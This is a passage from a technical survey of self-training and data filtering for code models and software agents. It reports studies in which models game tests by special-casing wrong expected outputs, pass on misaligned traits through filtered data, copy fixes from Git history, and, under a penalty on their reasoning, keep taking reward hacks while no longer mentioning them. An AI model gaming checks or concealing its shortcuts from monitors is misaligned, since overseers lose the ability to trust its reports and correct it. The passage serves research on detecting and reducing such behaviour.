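Zelikman and colleagues avoided this problem in a small study of STaR's rationales by using only questions that the model answered correctly both before and after training. They selected 50 rationales and showed 20 crowdworkers ten random questions each. The crowdworkers, who ranked the rationales by how well they justified the answer, were 30% more likely to rank STaR's above those from few-shot prompting ($p = 0.039$). If this means a ratio of 1.3 to 1, STaR's rationales ranked higher in about 57 of every 100 comparisons.

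The crowdworkers were also 74% more likely to prefer STaR's rationales to human ones from an earlier dataset. Zelikman and colleagues think this reflects how difficult it is to get good rationales from people, and they don't take it as evidence of human-level reasoning. The study covered only everyday multiple-choice questions, and it measured how convincing a rationale was, so a persuasive but false one could have done well.

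They also point out that the filter can strengthen a bias that helps the model answer the questions in a dataset. Rationalization can make this worse by drawing out biased answers that the model wouldn't have given unaided. They leave open how to remove bad reasoning that leads to correct answers.

### Training on honest programs that led to more cheating

Tests can also miss bad habits in the rationales, such as gaming the tests by writing a program to match the expected outputs without solving the problem. Some of these programs pass an ordinary filter. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that about 1.2% of the samples from OpenAI's o4-mini in a filtered fine-tuning dataset gamed the check.

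In August 2025, researchers trained GPT-4o-mini on a dataset of only honest solutions, with no programs that gamed the tests. Under one condition, the model gamed the tests more often after training than before.

1. Each problem came with visible tests, one of which was wrong. For example, a test might require the minimum of 10, 20 and 0 to be 20. A program could pass every test only by treating that input as a special case.
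2. The researchers sampled programs with a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the problem. It told the model to pass the tests even if this required special cases. Another model judged that 28% of the resulting programs gamed the tests.
3. They drew ten samples per problem to find honest ones, then removed any remaining programs that gamed the tests and inspected the data by hand. This left 146 examples.
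4. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these examples twice, once with the system prompt included and once with it removed.
5. They tested both models on new problems of the same kind.

Training on honest programs with the system prompt included made gaming the tests less common, as one would expect. Training on them without the prompt made gaming more common than in the untrained model. The increase was nearly as large as when the model was trained with the prompt and only on programs that gamed the tests. One commenter objected to this comparison because keeping the prompt may mainly teach the model to follow it.

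The rationales probably explain much of the result. The model mentioned the tests in half of them, stated an intention to pass the tests in 32%, and noticed that a test was wrong in 20%. In one rationale, it considered adding a condition to produce the test's wrong expected output, then decided to start with the correct logic and called `min`. The program contained no special case, but training on the whole sample also made the model more likely to consider one. Because the system prompt was removed, the model learned to do this without any instruction.

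The filter in this experiment screened out dishonest programs more strictly than a filter based on passing tests would have. Honest programs fail the incorrect test, so requiring every test to pass would have discarded them and kept the programs with special cases. Better tests alone would not have fixed the problem, because the bad habit was in the rationales.

Readers of the experiment raised several objections, some of which the researchers could answer.

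- The judge model may have missed some dishonest programs. The researchers found two or three that it had missed and removed them. They had also seen the same effect in a multiple-choice version, where the model picks one of two programs and no judge is needed.
- Filtering may have removed the problems where gaming comes most naturally, leaving those where the model talks about it but doesn't do it. Drawing ten samples per problem reduces this bias, since even a problem with frequent gaming usually yields an honest program.
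- The experiment didn't include a run on the programs alone or one with rewritten rationales. Either would show more directly whether the rationales caused the increase.
- The effect may depend on how often the model games tests to begin with. When the researchers trained other models on the same data without the system prompt, gaming increased in GPT-4o but decreased in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had started at high rates. In every model, though, it was more common than after training with the prompt included.

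The researchers don't think this explains why leading models game tests today. But self-training loops often sample with one prompt and train with another. STaR removes its hint before fine-tuning, and NExT drops its worked examples and the instruction to pretend. If the sampling prompt strongly pushes the model to pass the tests, removing it before training could have a similar effect. The reverse helped in later experiments, which sampled with a prompt that discouraged gaming and trained with a more permissive one.

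### Traits that filtering can't find

A reader could have found many of the suspicious rationales in that dataset. Subliminal learning is harder to detect because a model acquires a trait from text that appears unrelated to that trait. In the standard experiment (Cloud et al., 2025), a system prompt tells a teacher model that it loves a particular animal, such as owls. The teacher writes sequences of numbers, and the researchers remove anything that refers to the animal. A student that starts as the same model trains on these numbers and becomes more likely to name that animal as its favorite.

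Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, note that the effect also occurs when the teacher writes code or rationales, and they reproduced it on filtered code. They explain it through the model's activations, the numbers that it computes internally as it processes text. If $h(s, x)$ is the activation for system prompt $s$ and input $x$, the average effect of the trait prompt is

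$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[h(s_{\text{trait}}, x) - h(s_{\text{neutral}}, x)\right]$$

This vector slightly changes everything the teacher writes, including the numbers. A student that learns to imitate the numbers develops a similar shift in its own activations, which also changes how it answers questions about animals. When Blank and colleagues removed the vector from the teacher's activations while it wrote the data, the trait barely transferred. Traits that this kind of vector couldn't produce in the original model did not transfer either.

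Blank and colleagues found the effect only with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheaper form of fine-tuning that freezes the model's weights and trains a small set of additional ones. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, also found that it disappears when training updates all the weights. The effect also depends on the prompt. In one of their experiments, a Qwen model's rate of naming wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% when the system prompt was the same in training and testing, but was only 12.9% when tested without one. Nief and colleagues used number sequences, so these limits could differ for code.

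A self-training loop meets some of the conditions for subliminal learning. The teacher and the student are the same model, and developers often use the same prompt format in training and in use. Distillation from an unrelated model carries less risk, because the effect rarely transfers between different models. Updating all the weights also seems to reduce the risk, though it takes more memory.

Other work suggests that more harmful traits can pass through filtered or unrelated data. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that students distilled from a misaligned teacher became more misaligned, even when they trained on mathematics problems, but remained less misaligned than the teacher. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) found that unsafe habits reached students through filtered records of agents' actions. With models of 14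 and 32 billion parameters, the filter kept most of the data and the habits still transferred, so heavy selection by the filter can't be the only cause.

### Auditing the rationales that pass

A developer can estimate how many passing rationales are faulty by reading a sample, and can look for hidden habits by testing the trained model. Programs that passed the test audit described earlier are a good starting point, since they are less likely to be wrong.

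1. **Draw the sample.** Take about 100 passing rationales, with no more than one per problem, and include easy and hard problems. If 12 of the 100 are faulty, the 95% interval runs from about 7% to 20%. Mix in some rationales from failed samples and hide all the test results, so that readers can't use them to guess the answer.
2. **Judge the rationale before showing the program.** Readers mark each false statement and each missing edge case. They should run code to check claims about variable values. For each false statement, they also record whether the proposed method depends on it.
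3. **Compare the rationale with the program.** Readers match each proposed step to the lines that carry it out, then note skipped steps and unexplained code. They should read the complete training text, including anything after the program.
4. **Test whether the rationale helps.** Remove any finished code from it and ask a smaller model to solve the problem with and without what remains. The difference between the two pass rates is more informative than the proxy score alone. If people will read the rationales, ask a few programmers to find the bug or predict the program's output using them.
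5. **Test faithfulness on a small subset.** Replace a key step with a wrong one and let the model write the program from there. If the program never changes, the model may not be using the rationale. It may also have noticed the error and corrected it, so this test can't settle the question by itself.
6. **Search the whole dataset for habits.** Look for mentions of tests, expected outputs, special cases and rewards, and read a sample of the matches. Mentioning a test is often harmless, so compare the rate with that of rationales sampled under the prompt that users will see.
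7. **Test the model after training.** Give the original and trained models new problems with one wrong visible test, and count how often each writes a special case for it. Use the training prompt as well as other prompts, because a habit may appear only under one of them. This can reveal a habit with no visible sign in the rationales, but only if the developer knows what to test for.

Two people should label each rationale independently. When faults are rare, the percentage of matching labels can look better than it is, so Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

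$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. If two readers each label a random 12% of rationales as faulty, they agree 79% of the time. With that rate of chance agreement, an observed agreement of 90% gives a kappa of only about 0.53. Zhang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.82 for the experts who sorted their failed samples.

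On this evidence, models can help people check rationales but shouldn't replace them yet. When Zhang and colleagues asked three models to find faulty rationales, the best one alone found 9% of them on CoderEval and 24% on the SWE-bench tasks. Having the three models debate each rationale raised this to as much as 44% and 49%, so even the best results missed more than half. Those models date from late 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better. A developer can test this by running a current model on rationales that people have already labeled.

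## Adding a check on the reasoning

Reading a sample of passing rationales shows roughly how many are faulty, but it doesn't remove the faulty ones that nobody read. Researchers have tried three automatic checks that can cover every sample: a judge model scores the rationale, a second model tries to use it, or an interpreter tests its claims about the program. The projects below used these checks mainly as rewards in reinforcement learning, but a self-training loop could use the same scores to choose which passing samples to keep.

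### A judge behind the test filter

In *ReCode*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a judge without human labels. They had Qwen2.5-Coder-32B write a rationale for a coding problem, then an improved version and a degraded version. The improved version might leave out a redundant step, while the degraded one might contain a false statement or a gap in the logic. They trained the judge, a 7-billion-parameter model, to give the better rationale in each pair the higher score.

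In ReCode, the judge's score counts only if the program passes all its tests:

$$R = R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{test}} + \mathbb{1}[R_{\text{test}} = 1]\, R_{\text{judge}}$$

The format reward is 1 if the reply is laid out correctly, the test reward is the usual binary reward, and the judge's score lies between 0 and 1. A correctly formatted reply therefore gets a total reward of 1 if its program fails and between 2 and 3 if it passes.

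Without this gate, a failing program with a perfect rationale score would get 2, the same as a passing program whose rationale scored 0. On a problem that the model rarely solves, learning to write rationales that score well is easier than finding a solution. When Fan and colleagues removed the gate, the judge's scores rose to nearly 1.0 within 50 training steps, while performance on LiveCodeBench stagnated. Weighting the judge's score by the share of tests passed also worked worse than the strict gate.

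With the gate, ReCode did better than the test reward alone. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B averaged 50.4% over nine benchmark scores before training, 54.9% after GRPO with test and format rewards, and 58.5% after ReCode. This average gives small sets of problems as much weight as large ones. Almost half of the 3.6-point lead over GRPO comes from LiveCodeBench's easy and medium problems, where the percentages correspond to 39 of 94 problems solved with ReCode and 32 with GRPO. On the full BigCodeBench, a much larger set, the lead was 2 points. With a second model, Qwen3-4B, ReCode scored 36.1% on LiveCodeBench and GRPO scored 32.5%.

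The judge is weak. Fan and colleagues tested it on 219 pairs of rationales, each with one sound rationale and one with a clear logical flaw. It picked the sound one in 62.6% of pairs (95% interval about 56% to 69%). Guessing would get 50%, and the same model got 53.8% before training. Much larger models did little better, with 63.7% for GPT-4-Turbo and 66.9% for DeepSeek-V3.

Suppose 12% of passing rationales are faulty, and a developer draws two at random and keeps the one the judge prefers. If the judge is right 62.6% of the time when exactly one is faulty, the faulty share falls from 12% to about 9%. A perfect judge would reduce it to 1.4%. A judge like this can raise the share of sound rationales in a dataset, but its approval of a single rationale doesn't prove that the reasoning is right.

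The judge's accuracy could be even lower during training. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B wrote both the judge's training data and the benchmark's rationales, so the judge may have learned patterns specific to that model's writing. When Llama-3.1-70B wrote half of the training data, accuracy dropped to 55.3%. Fan and colleagues think mixing styles made the preference signal noisier, but the drop could also mean that the judge depends on the writer's style.

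GRPO can also magnify the judge's errors. If four programs pass and the judge scores their rationales 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.54, dividing by the group's standard deviation gives the last one an advantage of 1.73, the same as a single passing program among three failures would get under the test reward. When every program passes, a tiny difference in the judge's scores can therefore influence training as much as the difference between passing and failing the tests.

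It is therefore unclear why ReCode helped. The judge lets the model learn from groups in which every program passes, while under ordinary GRPO it learns nothing from them. The model trained with ReCode also wrote 23.4% fewer tokens on LiveCodeBench than the one trained with the test reward, so the judge may have discouraged rambling. The model's logic may also have improved, but higher pass rates don't establish that. Skywork, an existing reward model, was almost as accurate on the 219 pairs (61.6%) but worked less well as ReCode's judge over 500 training steps, so accuracy on the benchmark is a poor guide to a judge's usefulness in training.

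### Rewarding a rationale for the help it gives

A rationale can also earn credit for its effect on another model. This is the idea behind NExT's proxy evaluation, and Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, turn it into a reward. In their method, TraceLift, one model (the planner) writes a rationale and a frozen model (the executor) writes the program. Only the planner learns. The executor attempts the problem several times with the rationale and several times without it, and the difference between the two pass rates is the uplift:

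$$u = \hat{p}_{\text{with}} - \hat{p}_{\text{without}}$$

A separate judge gives the rationale a quality score $q$ between 0 and 1. The planner's reward is

$$R = 0.5\,R_{\text{test}} + 0.5\,q\,u$$

where $R_{\text{test}}$ is the test result for the program that the executor wrote from the rationale.

The buggy `second_largest` needs `<` in place of `<=`. If the executor repairs it in one of three attempts without help, and in all three with a rationale that correctly explains the bug, the rationale's uplift is 1 − 1/3, or 2/3. With a quality score of 0.9, its reward is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 2/3, or 0.8. The table compares this rationale with three others, using made-up quality scores.

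| Rationale | Quality | Passes with it | Uplift | Test reward | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `rest` contains the largest number, so use `<` | 0.9 | 3 of 3 | 2/3 | 1 | 0.80 |
| The loop stops too early, so use `<` | 0.3 | 3 of 3 | 2/3 | 1 | 0.60 |
| The comparison needs fixing | 0.6 | 1 of 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| The list is in the wrong order, so sort it first | 0.6 | 0 of 3 | −1/3 | 0 | −0.10 |

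Neither uplift nor proxy evaluation can detect the false explanation in the second row or penalize a rationale for containing the finished program. The judge has to do both, and its scoring guide for code includes a mark for rationales that don't give away the implementation.

Han and colleagues trained the judge on 6,000 problems, half in code and half in mathematics. Each problem had a reference rationale and several versions with a small planted error, such as a missing edge case or a range off by one. A language model graded all the rationales, and the judge learned to predict the grades.

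They compared TraceLift with training the planner on test results alone. The table shows the average pass@1 over four code benchmarks and three runs.

| Planner | Untrained | Test reward only | TraceLift | Gain over test reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.5% | 52.3% | 54.9% | 2.6 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.8% | 32.5% | 34.5% | 2.0 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 64.7% | 65.9% | 68.3% | 2.4 points |

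TraceLift's gains are modest, but it led on all four benchmarks for all three models. Toward the end of training, Qwen2.5-7B's rationales averaged 136 tokens with TraceLift and 166 with the test reward, so longer rationales don't explain the gains.

Uplift seems essential to the result. When Han and colleagues used the quality score without uplift, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 51.6%, slightly below the model trained on test results alone. A judge can score a rationale highly even if it is too vague for the executor to use. Han and colleagues didn't report results for uplift without the quality score, so the judge's contribution is unknown. This matters because uplift requires only tests and a second model, while the judge requires its own training data.

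The results also varied with the number of attempts used to estimate uplift. The average was 53.8% with one attempt, 54.9% with three and 53.2% with five. Han and colleagues suggest that averaging over five attempts smooths away useful differences between rationales. The variation could also be random differences between training runs, in which case a gain of about 2 points is less reliable than it looks.

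The formula has two odd consequences. If the executor already solves a problem every time, uplift can't be positive, so a better explanation gets no extra reward. When a rationale is harmful, a higher quality score increases the penalty. The last rationale in the first table loses 0.10, but it would lose only 0.05 if its quality score were 0.3. Setting negative uplift to zero would remove the second problem, and the failed test would still lower the reward.

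Measuring uplift also takes more compute than using a judge alone. For each problem, the executor writes three programs for each of eight rationales, or 24 in total, plus three more without a rationale. A self-training loop could avoid most of this work by measuring uplift only for rationales that have already led to a passing program.

### Comparing claims with the interpreter

Running the program can check some statements in a rationale without a judge. For example, the interpreter can confirm or refute the claim that `rest` is `[1, 2]` after the loop. Two methods from 2026, StepCodeReasoner and CodeThinker, apply this kind of check to code reasoning, where the model receives a finished program and an input and works out what the program will return.

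In StepCodeReasoner, Wang and colleagues have a language model insert `print` statements into the program, after important assignments and loops and before the function returns. The model being trained writes reasoning before each `print` and then predicts the statement's output. Each correct prediction earns a reward, with a bonus that grows when later predictions are also correct.

CodeThinker is stricter. Qin and colleagues divide the program into blocks and check every variable value that the model states after each one. The step reward is

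$$R_{\text{steps}} = 2 \cdot \frac{\sum_t w_t \prod_{j \le t} \delta_j}{\sum_t w_t}$$

where $\delta_j$ is 1 if block $j$ and its values are correct and 0 otherwise, and the weight $w_t$ is larger for blocks with more loops and conditions. Because the $\delta_j$ are multiplied together, one wrong block cancels the credit for every block after it. A correct final answer adds 2 points, but only if every step was correct.

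For example, the buggy `second_largest` could have three blocks: the setup (weight 1), the loop (weight 3) and the return (weight 1). Suppose that for the input `[1, 2, 3]`, the model correctly predicts that `top` is 3, wrongly predicts that `rest` is `[1, 3]` after the loop, and correctly predicts that the function returns 3. A reward based on the output alone would give full credit. CodeThinker gives 2 × 1/5, or 0.4 out of a possible 4.

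These errors are common even when the final answer is correct. On CRUXEval, a benchmark of short Python functions, Wang and colleagues compared rewarding a model only for its final answer with rewarding it for each step. With final-answer rewards, the model predicted 84.5% of outputs correctly but only 66.3% of intermediate values. With step rewards, it predicted 91.6% of outputs and 80.7% of intermediate values correctly, so about a fifth of the intermediate values were still wrong.

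Qin and colleagues measured the share of blocks that the model completes before its first mistake. Training raised that share from 14.6% to 55.1%. Some of the increase may come from the model learning to divide programs into the expected blocks, because a block in the wrong place also counts as a mistake.

Better tracing did not make the models much better at writing programs. CodeThinker raised the average score on five code-generation benchmarks by 0.13 points, from 72.23% to 72.36%. StepCodeReasoner averaged 64.8% on three benchmarks, compared with 63.4% for the model it started from. Predicting what a program does is a different task from choosing an algorithm, so this check will probably improve the accuracy of the rationales more than the pass rate.

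### Which rationales the interpreter can check

The interpreter can check a claim about a particular program running on a particular input. This suits program repair, because the buggy program already exists when the model writes its rationale. For example, the previous section gave a false explanation that the loop stops before it reaches the last number. Recording the values of `n` easily refutes this, since `n` reaches 3 on the input `[1, 2, 3]`.

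A rationale for a new program is harder to check. When the model writes that it should remove duplicates before sorting, there is no code to run yet. Running the finished program can show whether it removed them, but not whether the model had a good reason to choose that method. A single run also can't establish that an algorithm is fast enough or that an edge case can't occur.

*Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues, 2025) sorts the mistakes of four reasoning models into nine types. The models predicted what 427 programs would return for various inputs, and the researchers analyzed the wrong predictions. Several types of mistake, including calculation errors, indexing errors and skipped statements, would usually produce a wrong variable value. Others, such as failing to verify a conclusion, may not.

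StepCodeReasoner works only on Python and excludes programs that print more than ten lines. It also doesn't print inside loops, so it can miss a mistake partway through one. Its format uses about 1.5 times as many tokens as an earlier method's.

A developer could add a check like this to NExT's loop as follows.

1. Leave the execution trace out of the prompt. If the model can see the trace, it can copy the values without working them out.
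2. Choose the points at which the rationale must state a value. If the model chooses, it can state only the obvious ones, such as the value of the input.
3. Run the buggy program and compare its values with the stated ones.
4. Keep the sample only if the values match and the repaired program passes its tests.

Requiring a strict match discards a lot of data. If each rationale states five values and each value has an independent 90% chance of being right, only 59% of rationales get all five right. This is acceptable if enough samples remain for each problem. The check also covers only the stated values, so a rationale that traces the bug correctly but gives a wrong reason for the fix can still pass.

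### When training penalizes what a rationale says

All three checks can reward a model for changing its rationales even if the behavior behind them stays the same. For example, Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. The shortcuts were reward hacks, ways to score well without doing the task as intended.

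Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, terms associated with reward hacking became 61% less common in the reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

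If shortcuts increased by the same 26%, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end. The number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while the number it did mention fell only from 89 to 80. Someone counting hacking-related words would have seen a large improvement while the problem was getting worse.

In a comparable run where the penalty no longer took the reasoning into account, the model kept mentioning hacks at roughly the same rate. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline in open discussion of hacks. But the affected run was small and not part of any production model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. Dragan and Popa cite the incident as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

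*CoT Monitoring*, an earlier paper from OpenAI (2025), found that GPT-4o could catch a stronger model hacking its coding tasks by reading its reasoning, and that this could work far better than looking only at its actions and outputs. Adding the monitor to the reward could also produce more capable and better-aligned agents when the training pressure was light. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* why more pressure is risky. A monitor makes mistakes, and training can reinforce hacking that it misses, so a monitor that works at first may miss most hacking later.

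ReCode's gate doesn't prevent this, because a program that games its tests also passes the gate. The gate stops the model from giving up correctness to get a higher score from the judge. But if the judge gives lower scores to rationales that discuss special cases for the tests, the model can raise its reward by leaving that discussion out. Uplift and variable values are harder to fake, because the rationale has to help another model or match a real run. Neither check shows that the rationale mentions everything that influenced the program.

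### Whether dropping samples carries the same risk

A self-training loop drops samples instead of penalizing them, so we can only infer whether filtering on rationale text would have a similar effect to Google's penalty.

Suppose that of 100 samples that pass their tests, 80 are honest solutions, 16 take a shortcut and discuss it in the rationale, and 4 take one without mentioning it. A developer searches the rationales for suspicious statements and removes 90% of the openly discussed shortcuts. This leaves 85.6 samples on average, of which 5.6 take a shortcut, so the shortcut rate falls from 20% to 6.5%. But the share of shortcuts that go unmentioned rises from 20% to 71%, which makes the remaining shortcuts harder to detect from the rationales.

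If shortcuts and honest attempts pass equally often, further rounds can raise silent shortcuts from 4% of the data to at most 4.8%, the share they would have if every open shortcut were gone. Silent shortcuts grow faster when shortcuts pass more often than honest attempts, as they do when a test is wrong or very hard to satisfy. If shortcuts pass twice as often, the test filter doubles the ratio of silent shortcuts to honest solutions in each new round. The ratio rises from 5 per 100 to 40 per 100 after three more rounds, assuming that the pass rates stay fixed and the model reproduces the filtered mix. Open shortcuts nearly disappear over the same period because the text filter keeps removing them.

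The filter therefore works similarly to a penalty, since both make unflagged samples relatively more common. The risk is probably smaller in a loop with one or two rounds, because the model gets far fewer chances to adapt to the filter than over hundreds of reinforcement-learning steps. Restarting from the original weights may also help, but only partly, since the newest model still generates the next round's data.

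Keeping the suspicious rationales isn't safe either, because in the earlier experiment, training on honest programs led to more cheating. A better first step is to remove the reason for the shortcut by correcting wrong tests or adding hidden ones. This catches both open and silent shortcuts because the tests check what the program does. If a developer still needs a text filter, a second detector that never influences the training data can show whether shortcuts are becoming silent. This detector should examine the programs as well as the rationales, and the developer should repeat the audit's check for special cases after every round.

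Hu and colleagues propose a different use for flagged samples: their method, GRAFT, trains the model on them but confines the resulting changes to a separate set of parameters, which the developer deletes after training. In their experiments, this deletion could also prevent hacks the monitor had missed. The experiments used reinforcement learning with small models and simple monitors, so the method still needs testing on larger models and in a self-training loop.

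## Filtering the multi-step runs of software agents

Each sample so far has been a rationale followed by one program. A software agent works in many smaller steps. It reads an issue in a code repository, then repeatedly writes a thought, runs a command and receives the output until it submits a patch. The full sequence of thoughts, commands and outputs is called a trajectory, or a run.

The tests still run only once, at the end, so every step gets the same label. If an agent finds the right file and reproduces the bug but then writes a faulty fix, the filter discards the good steps along with the bad one. If an agent makes a wrong edit, notices and recovers, the filter keeps the wrong edit, and fine-tuning teaches the model to make it.

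Any one step usually has little influence on the final result, so keeping only the runs that pass lowers the share of bad steps only modestly. In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) had Claude 4 Sonnet mark the harmful steps in 10,000 runs from a public dataset, without telling it which runs had passed. It marked 4.1% of the steps in passing runs and 7.1% in failed ones. Since 39% of the dataset's runs pass, keeping only those would lower the share of marked steps from about 5.9% to 4.1%. In the earlier study of single programs, the share of faulty rationales fell from 76% to 12% after filtering.

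### The standard recipe

1. Collect tasks, each with a repository, a description of an issue and hidden tests.
2. Run an agent on every task, usually with a strong teacher model and a limit on steps or cost.
3. Apply the agent's patch, run the tests, and keep the run only if they pass.
4. Cap the number of runs per task so that easy tasks don't dominate.
5. Fine-tune the student on the agent's thoughts and commands. The command outputs stay in the context, but the student doesn't learn to predict them.

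In *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) built 2,438 tasks from 11 Python projects. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced 491 passing runs, which averaged about 19 turns and 19,000 tokens. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on these runs raised its score from 7.0% to 20.6% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 GitHub issues screened by people.

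Self-training lowered the model's score in the same project. The fine-tuned model attempted each task six times, which produced 868 passing runs. Pan and colleagues trained the original model on these runs together with the teachers' 491, and it scored 8.7% on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of 300 issues. Training on the teachers' runs alone gave 15.3%. Self-training did help a 7-billion-parameter model that followed a fixed workflow with fewer decisions to make, but its score rose only from 7.0% to 10.0% over two rounds.

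*SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) made tasks more cheaply by breaking working code. A language model or a script introduced bugs into 128 repositories, and the changes that made at least one existing test fail became about 50,000 tasks. Agents, mostly running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, made 17,906 attempts at 8,686 of these tasks, and 36% of the attempts succeeded. Keeping at most three successful runs per task left 5,016 runs, and the same Qwen model reached 40.2% after training on them. With only 500 runs it reached 28.2%, so more data accounted for much of the gain over SWE-Gym, though the SWE-smith runs also came from a stronger teacher.

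In more than a quarter of its runs, the trained agent issued the same kind of command at least ten times in a row, compared with under 4% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Runs with ten repetitions failed 89% of the time. The filter may be partly responsible. A run stuck in a loop usually fails, so the filter removes it from the data and training never penalizes the loop.

### Open agents in 2026

*From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) started from the same Qwen model and reached 62.2%, far above these earlier scores.

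| Training data for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Kept only passing runs | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7.0% |
| SWE-Gym, 491 runs | Yes | 20.6% |
| SWE-smith, 5,016 runs | Yes | 40.2% |
| SWE-HERO, 300,000 runs without executing code, then 13,200 with it | No | 62.2% |

The best result in the table came from training without a test filter. In the first stage, the teacher, Qwen3-Coder-480B, could read and edit files but not run code. Ludwig and colleagues discarded runs that broke this rule, reached the step limit, changed nothing, edited test files or made repeated tool errors. In the second stage, they discarded runs for the last four reasons but kept failed runs because they had so few. The table doesn't show that filtering is useless, because the teacher was also much stronger than the earlier ones and the student could read longer contexts.

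In April 2026, the other leading open agents of this size scored about the same. OpenSWE-32B scored 62.4%, and SWE-Master-32B, which added reinforcement learning, scored 61.4%. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) reports 71.2% for a 30-billion-parameter model that was fine-tuned and then trained by reinforcement learning with rewards for individual steps, though that score also depends on extra guidance while the agent works. The much larger open-weight model MiniMax-M2.5 scored 80.2%.

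Some published scores are too high because agents can find the real fix in the repository's Git history. In *SWE-Lego*, Tao, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured 57.6% for their 32-billion-parameter model when it could do this and 52.6% when it couldn't. Ludwig and colleagues blocked this shortcut, but many papers don't report whether they did. The shortcut can also contaminate training data, since a run that copies the fix passes every test. Tao and colleagues removed the later history before collecting runs and discarded passing runs that had edited the tests.

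### Preparing for reinforcement learning

Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025), in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, used a filtered round of self-training as a warm-up. They ran Qwen2.5-72B ten times on each of 7,249 tasks and kept the 6,548 runs that passed, about 9% of the total. Because the model's main weakness before this training was writing commands in the wrong format, they left any step that caused a formatting error out of the loss. They then fine-tuned the model for one pass through the data.

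They then ran two stages of reinforcement learning, using a variant of GRPO. The second stage doubled the context length and the maximum number of steps. The last column of the table covers newer GitHub issues that weren't in the training data.

| Stage | SWE-bench Verified pass@1 | SWE-bench Verified pass@10 | Newer issues pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 11.4% | 31.0% | 14.5% |
| After filtered fine-tuning | 20.5% | 43.0% | 22.5% |
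| After reinforcement learning, stage 1 | 35.7% | 54.6% | 36.5% |
| After reinforcement learning, stage 2 | 39.0% | 58.4% | 35.0% |

The pass@10 column shows why the warm-up is useful. With GRPO, the model learns nothing from a task when every run in the group fails, and Golubev and colleagues used groups of ten. On tasks like those in SWE-bench Verified, all ten runs of the untrained model would fail 69% of the time. After the warm-up this falls to 57%, so less compute goes to runs that produce no training signal. Golubev and colleagues don't report a training run without the warm-up, so its contribution to the final 39.0% is unknown.

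This self-training worked where Pan and colleagues' attempt failed, perhaps because its model had an easy problem to fix. A model that often gets the command format wrong can learn a lot from its own correctly formatted runs. Pan and colleagues' model had already learned the format from its teachers' runs, and its own runs then outnumbered the teachers' by almost two to one.

Reinforcement learning doesn't solve the labeling problem either. GRPO gives every token in a run the same advantage, so a wrong edit in a passing run still gets credit. It does let a developer penalize loops, which a filter can't do. Golubev and colleagues reduced the reward for runs with too many steps. They also warn against the common practice of discarding runs that exceed the context limit, because many of these are stuck in loops and training should include them as failures.

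### Masking wrong steps

Slinko and colleagues give each step its own weight. Suppose the function `second_largest` returns `sorted(nums)[-2]`. An issue reports that the function returns 5 for `[5, 5, 4]` and adds that it should return `None` if a list has no second value. An agent makes the following run, which fails a hidden test on the list `[3]`.

| Step | Thought and command | Output | Weight under the test filter | Weight with masking |
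|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find the function and open its file | The source code | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | Reproduce the bug with `[5, 5, 4]` | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | Conclude that the index counts from the wrong end, and change `-2` to `1` | Still 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Notice the repeated 5, and change the line to `sorted(set(nums))[-2]` | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | Submit without handling lists like `[3]` | Run ends | 0 | 0 |

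The test filter discards the whole run. With masking, a critic model marks steps 3 and 5 as harmful, and the loss for the run is

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{5} w_t \sum_j \log p_\theta(a_{t,j} \mid h_t, a_{t,<j})$$

where $w_t$ is the weight of step $t$, $a_{t,j}$ is the $j$-th token that the agent wrote in that step, and $h_t$ is everything before it. Only steps 1, 2 and 4 contribute. Step 3 and its output remain in $h_4$, so the model learns to write step 4 after seeing a failed edit. It practices recovering from the mistake without practicing the mistake.

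Deleting a step can remove the reason for the next one. *SWE-Mirror* (2025) compared masking with deleting steps that caused errors in otherwise successful runs. Masking worked better for models with 7 and 32 billion parameters at every amount of data tested.

To measure the benefit, Slinko and colleagues took 5,000 passing and 5,000 failed runs from SWE-smith and trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on different combinations.

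| Training data | SWE-bench Verified pass@1 | pass@7 |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 runs | 28.5% | 43.8% |
| 5,000 passing runs | 30.9% | 45.8% |
| 5,000 passing runs and 5,000 masked failed runs | 32.2% | 45.8% |
| 10,000 runs, all masked | 29.4% | 41.2% |

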